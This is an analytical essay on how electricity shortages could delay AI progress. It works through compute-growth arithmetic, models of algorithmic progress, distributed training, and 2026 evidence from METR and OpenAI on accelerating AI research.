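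This estimate assumes that power would grow by a factor of 2.3 a year with ample supply, slightly faster than the past rate for training runs, but only 1.5 in a shortage. In both cases, computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms improve threefold. The time needed for a given increase is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With ample supply, computing grows by a factor of 2.3 × 1.4 = 3.22 a year, so a tenfold increase takes log 10 ÷ log 3.22 = 2.0 years.

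| | Ample power | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in power | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Yearly growth in physical computing | 3.22 times | 2.1 times |
| Time to tenfold physical computing | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 9.7 times | 6.3 times |
| Time to hundredfold effective compute | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |

The shortage delays the tenfold increase in physical computing by more than a year, but the hundredfold increase in effective compute by only about six months. The second delay is shorter because better algorithms supply nearly half of the growth in effective compute when power is ample, and in this example the shortage doesn't slow algorithmic progress.

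A hundredfold increase in the computing used for training is large. Two in a row would equal the roughly 10,000-fold increase from OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write only rudimentary text, to GPT-4.

### A late start or slower growth

If a one-time delay makes power arrive a year late everywhere, and power then grows by a factor of 2.3 a year as before, companies will at any given date have 43 percent of the power they would otherwise have had. Effective compute grows by a factor of 9.7 a year, so it takes 4.4 months to grow by the missing factor of 2.3. AI would therefore reach every later milestone 4.4 months late, and the delay wouldn't grow.

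This assumes that companies put off buying chips and get newer ones when the power arrives. If they have already bought the chips and store them for a year, they also lose a year of efficiency gains, and the delay is about six months.

Slower growth has a small effect at first, but the effect accumulates. The table uses the same rates as before.

| Milestone due with ample power in | Power at that date, as a share of the ample case | Milestone arrives late by |
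|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% | 3 months |
| 2 years | 43% | 6 months |
| 4 years | 18% | 11 months |

Epoch AI estimates that power problems add months to data center construction, which is close to a one-time delay. A one-time delay of six months would set effective compute back by two or three months. The greater danger is that makers of turbines, transformers and generators could expand more slowly than AI companies want to. Each year's data centers would then wait longer than the previous year's, and growth would slow.

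Neither calculation applies when chips are scarcer than power, because extra power would then go unused.

### Better algorithms also need computing

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, often many times at small scale before a large run. A power shortage would leave them fewer chips for these experiments, so algorithms might not keep improving threefold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this effect. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, by the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months. The model has two equations:

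*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the computing used for training, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the computing used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on experiments. β determines how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ determines how much additional computing helps.

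In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If the growth of computing slows by half, algorithmic progress also slows by half, and so does the growth of the time horizon. (These are logarithmic growth rates, which suit quantities that multiply each year.)

In the earlier example, the shortage cuts the logarithmic growth rate of physical computing by 37 percent. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, algorithms improve about twofold a year instead of threefold. A hundredfold increase in effective compute then takes 3.2 years instead of 2.0, a delay of 14 months, compared with six if only physical computing slows. On the same assumptions, the time horizon would double every 11 months instead of seven, and AI would take 37 months instead of 23 to handle tasks ten times as long.

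The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic plot. After they accounted for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent when they adjusted for the amount of training data each model had. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are too few to be conclusive.

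One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of its computing slows from about 2028. If computing kept growing at its past rate, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown it would take until 2033. Completing them 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

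These dates illustrate a spending slowdown, and a power shortage could differ in size and timing. The trend they start from is also out of date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Faster progress before 2028 would bring AI closer to the milestone by the time the slowdown started, which would shorten the delay.

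The model probably also exaggerates the effect of a shortage because it treats experiments as the only input to algorithmic research. This rules out AI systems speeding up the research by doing more of the thinking and programming. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding human labor to the model makes algorithmic progress depend less on computing, unless the growth of labor slows too.

The model might also understate the damage, because some algorithms help only when a training run is large. Slower growth in computing would postpone their benefits even if researchers had already found them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large run four times as efficient. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably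 measure their algorithms every few months at close to their current scale.

### How much power one model needs

The largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts in 2025, and Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect them to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. They forecast this by dividing the expected growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency and in the length of training runs. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and length 1.15-fold, the power needed for each run grows 2.8-fold a year.

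A company could halve the power needed for a 100-day training run by spreading it over 200 days, but the model would come out 100 days later, and competitors might have found better methods by then. Training runs have been getting 26 to 50 percent longer each year. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow to 10 to 20 percent a year because many runs already take more than 100 days.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the same range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs in 2030. It concludes that energy constraints are unlikely to stop AI training from growing this decade. The matching range suggests that the report relied on the earlier forecast, in which case it adds little independent evidence for that range. Its conclusion also does not rule out a delay, because training could keep growing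 at a slower pace.

### Training on several sites at once

A training run can draw its power from several sites. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* described how a company could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need about 0.8 GW on average, less than the 1.2 GW planned for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas.

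The simplest way to train one model across several sites is to give each site a copy of the model and different data to train it on. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated, average them, and continue from the same updated model. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one full set of changes takes up about 16 terabits at 16 bits per parameter. A dedicated fiber link carrying 10 terabits a second could send it in under two seconds, while a home connection uploading 60 megabits a second would take about three days.

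Large companies have begun building such fiber links. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, but did not disclose how many or how far apart they were.

Volunteers and small companies can also train models over the ordinary internet, using methods that exchange less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that this kind of training is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to match the leading developers' computing power this decade.

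Spreading a training run over several sites makes it easier to use small amounts of spare capacity in different regions. It also reduces the effect of a late grid connection at any one site. If one of twelve equal sites isn't ready, the company can start with 92 percent of the planned power. But the run needs at least as much total power as it would at a single site, and every site still needs its own transformers and grid connection or generators. Distributed training can therefore prevent a local shortage from delaying a particular model, but it can't make up for a national shortage.

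Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they rely on distributed training, which suggests that developers still find large sites practical.

### Moving power and replacing chips

A company short of power can also protect its most important training run by cutting other work. Suppose a company has 3 GW, divided equally among training, experiments and running models for users, as Epoch AI estimated for the industry in 2025. The company planned for its power to grow 2.3-fold a year, but it grows only 1.5-fold, and the company still gives training a third of the power it had planned to have.

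| | Planned power | Actual power | Left for experiments and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 6.9 GW | 4.5 GW | 2.2 GW of a planned 4.6 |
| After 2 years | 15.9 GW | 6.8 GW | 1.5 GW of a planned 10.6 |

In the first year, the company has to halve everything else, which is painful but possible. By the second year, experiments and users together have less than the 2 GW they started with. The company would lose revenue it needs to pay for its chips, and running fewer experiments would slow its progress on algorithms. Shifting power can cover a short delay but not several years of slow growth.

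Epoch AI found that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so they could also get more by outbidding cloud customers and companies with less valuable uses. The most advanced models might then arrive on time, while other AI services became slower or more expensive.

Replacing old chips gets more computing from the same power supply. If new chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, a new chip does about 2.7 times as much work per watt as a three-year-old one. A company that replaced its chips steadily, keeping their average age the same, would increase its computing by 40 percent a year on a fixed power supply.

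The formula already includes that growth, because it assumes that efficiency across all the chips in use keeps improving. In a shortage, fewer new sites would open, so the average chip would get older unless companies retired old ones faster. Replacing them early costs tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt and requires chips that may themselves be scarce. Old data centers may also need liquid cooling before they can hold the newest racks. Owners have little reason to replace chips early while they can find power for new ones elsewhere, but a severe shortage would make it worthwhile.

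### Power in published timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level usually account for power only indirectly, if at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays and Epoch AI's study of scaling through 2030 are exceptions. Both examined whether the country could supply the electricity and concluded that it probably could.

Whitfill and colleagues include slower growth in computing but derive it from spending plans. METR's *Notes* summarize another model, an eight-parameter one that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, which predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. Models of this type have no separate term for power, so someone who expects a shortage has to enter it as slower growth in computing.

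A forecast that simply extends past progress assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, including growth in power of more than twofold a year. Such a forecast is optimistic if power runs short, but a shortage is only one reason the trend might change.

Errors in measuring capability may be larger than the delay from a power shortage. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it takes almost three years to grow by a factor of 33. In the worked examples, a power shortage delays any milestone due within two years by less than a year and a half.

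### Is progress outrunning computing?

Two analyses by METR in November 2026 suggest that AI is improving faster than the growth of computing alone would explain. The first examined Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes the findings:

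- Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace.
- The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.
- Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.
- AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, by a tentative estimate.

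Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models from mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

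*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's discussion thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation for why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's speedup was similar in size, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later, with AI assistance playing a smaller part.

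If AI assistance is the main cause of faster algorithmic progress, algorithmic research depends less on human labor than before, but it still depends on computing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. When labor and experiments matter equally, doubling or tripling algorithmic progress through labor alone takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labor, because ideas also become harder to find. Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

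Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips. Tadepalli uses this formula for the pace of software progress:

Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli finds that counting the extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments and the final training of a model use separate compute.

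The same formula gives a rough idea of what a shortage would do to research. If a company had only half the computing it planned to use for experiments, software progress would be 27 percent slower. The company would need 76 percent more labor to make up the difference. AI systems could supply that labor, but they run on chips too, so the company would have to find power for them.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic had been adding computing capacity quickly. Patel estimated in March that Anthropic could more than double its capacity by the end of 2026. Anthropic's rapid progress therefore doesn't show that AI could keep speeding up research with little new power.

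Smaller AI companies give some idea of how a computing shortage affects development. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that such a gap makes it harder for the smaller companies to run experiments. But they can learn from the leaders' models, and a shortage that slowed the leaders would leave everyone with less to copy.

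### What OpenAI's data show

METR's second analysis used data that OpenAI released on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. METR studied 13 of these models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast.

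If algorithms stay the same, each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in computing. The sudden improvement is therefore a sign that methods or data also got better, unless OpenAI greatly enlarged its training runs at the same time. The loss data alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

According to LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with unused computing capacity to draw on. If this is right, part of the improvement was a one-time catch-up rather than a lasting acceleration, and OpenAI could make it so quickly because the chips and power were already there.

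Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't measure this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

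Broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden change in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that this difference may arise because models vary in how well they use longer outputs. The sevenfold figure therefore greatly overstates any acceleration in overall capability.

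In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models, those with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. The result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. If it does, being unable to power larger pretraining runs would by itself slow progress by about half. A general power shortage could slow it further, because reinforcement learning and longer answers also use computing power.

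### Could algorithms be the limit instead?

Trouble with algorithms has already held back pretraining at OpenAI for longer than a typical power delay would. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. If gw is right, much of this is due to OpenAI's difficulty in enlarging its training runs, which more electricity would not have solved.

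But models kept improving during those years through reinforcement learning and reasoning, and when pretraining began to improve again, it improved quickly. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining has not reached its limit. Algorithmic limits could therefore plausibly delay one company or method, but the evidence from 2026 is against a general stall.

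A slowdown could still come later. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing and could no longer grow by taking computing from other work. More chips and power would relieve that slowdown, even though it would look like an algorithmic limit.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes another disagreement among researchers, over what happens when AI does most of the research. Some expect AI to find better algorithms so quickly that it makes years of progress in a single year, even with a fixed supply of chips. Others think that a lack of computing, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, would prevent this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AI could be less than a year from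 improving itself without human help if the trend METR found continued, but adds that bottlenecks or mistaken estimates could make this wrong.

The effect of a power delay depends on how fast algorithms improve. At the rates used earlier, including a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, a one-year delay in power sets effective compute back by 4.4 months. If algorithms stopped improving, the setback would be 8.5 months, because most of the recovery would have to come from more chips and power. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, without needing more computing for research, the setback would be three months.
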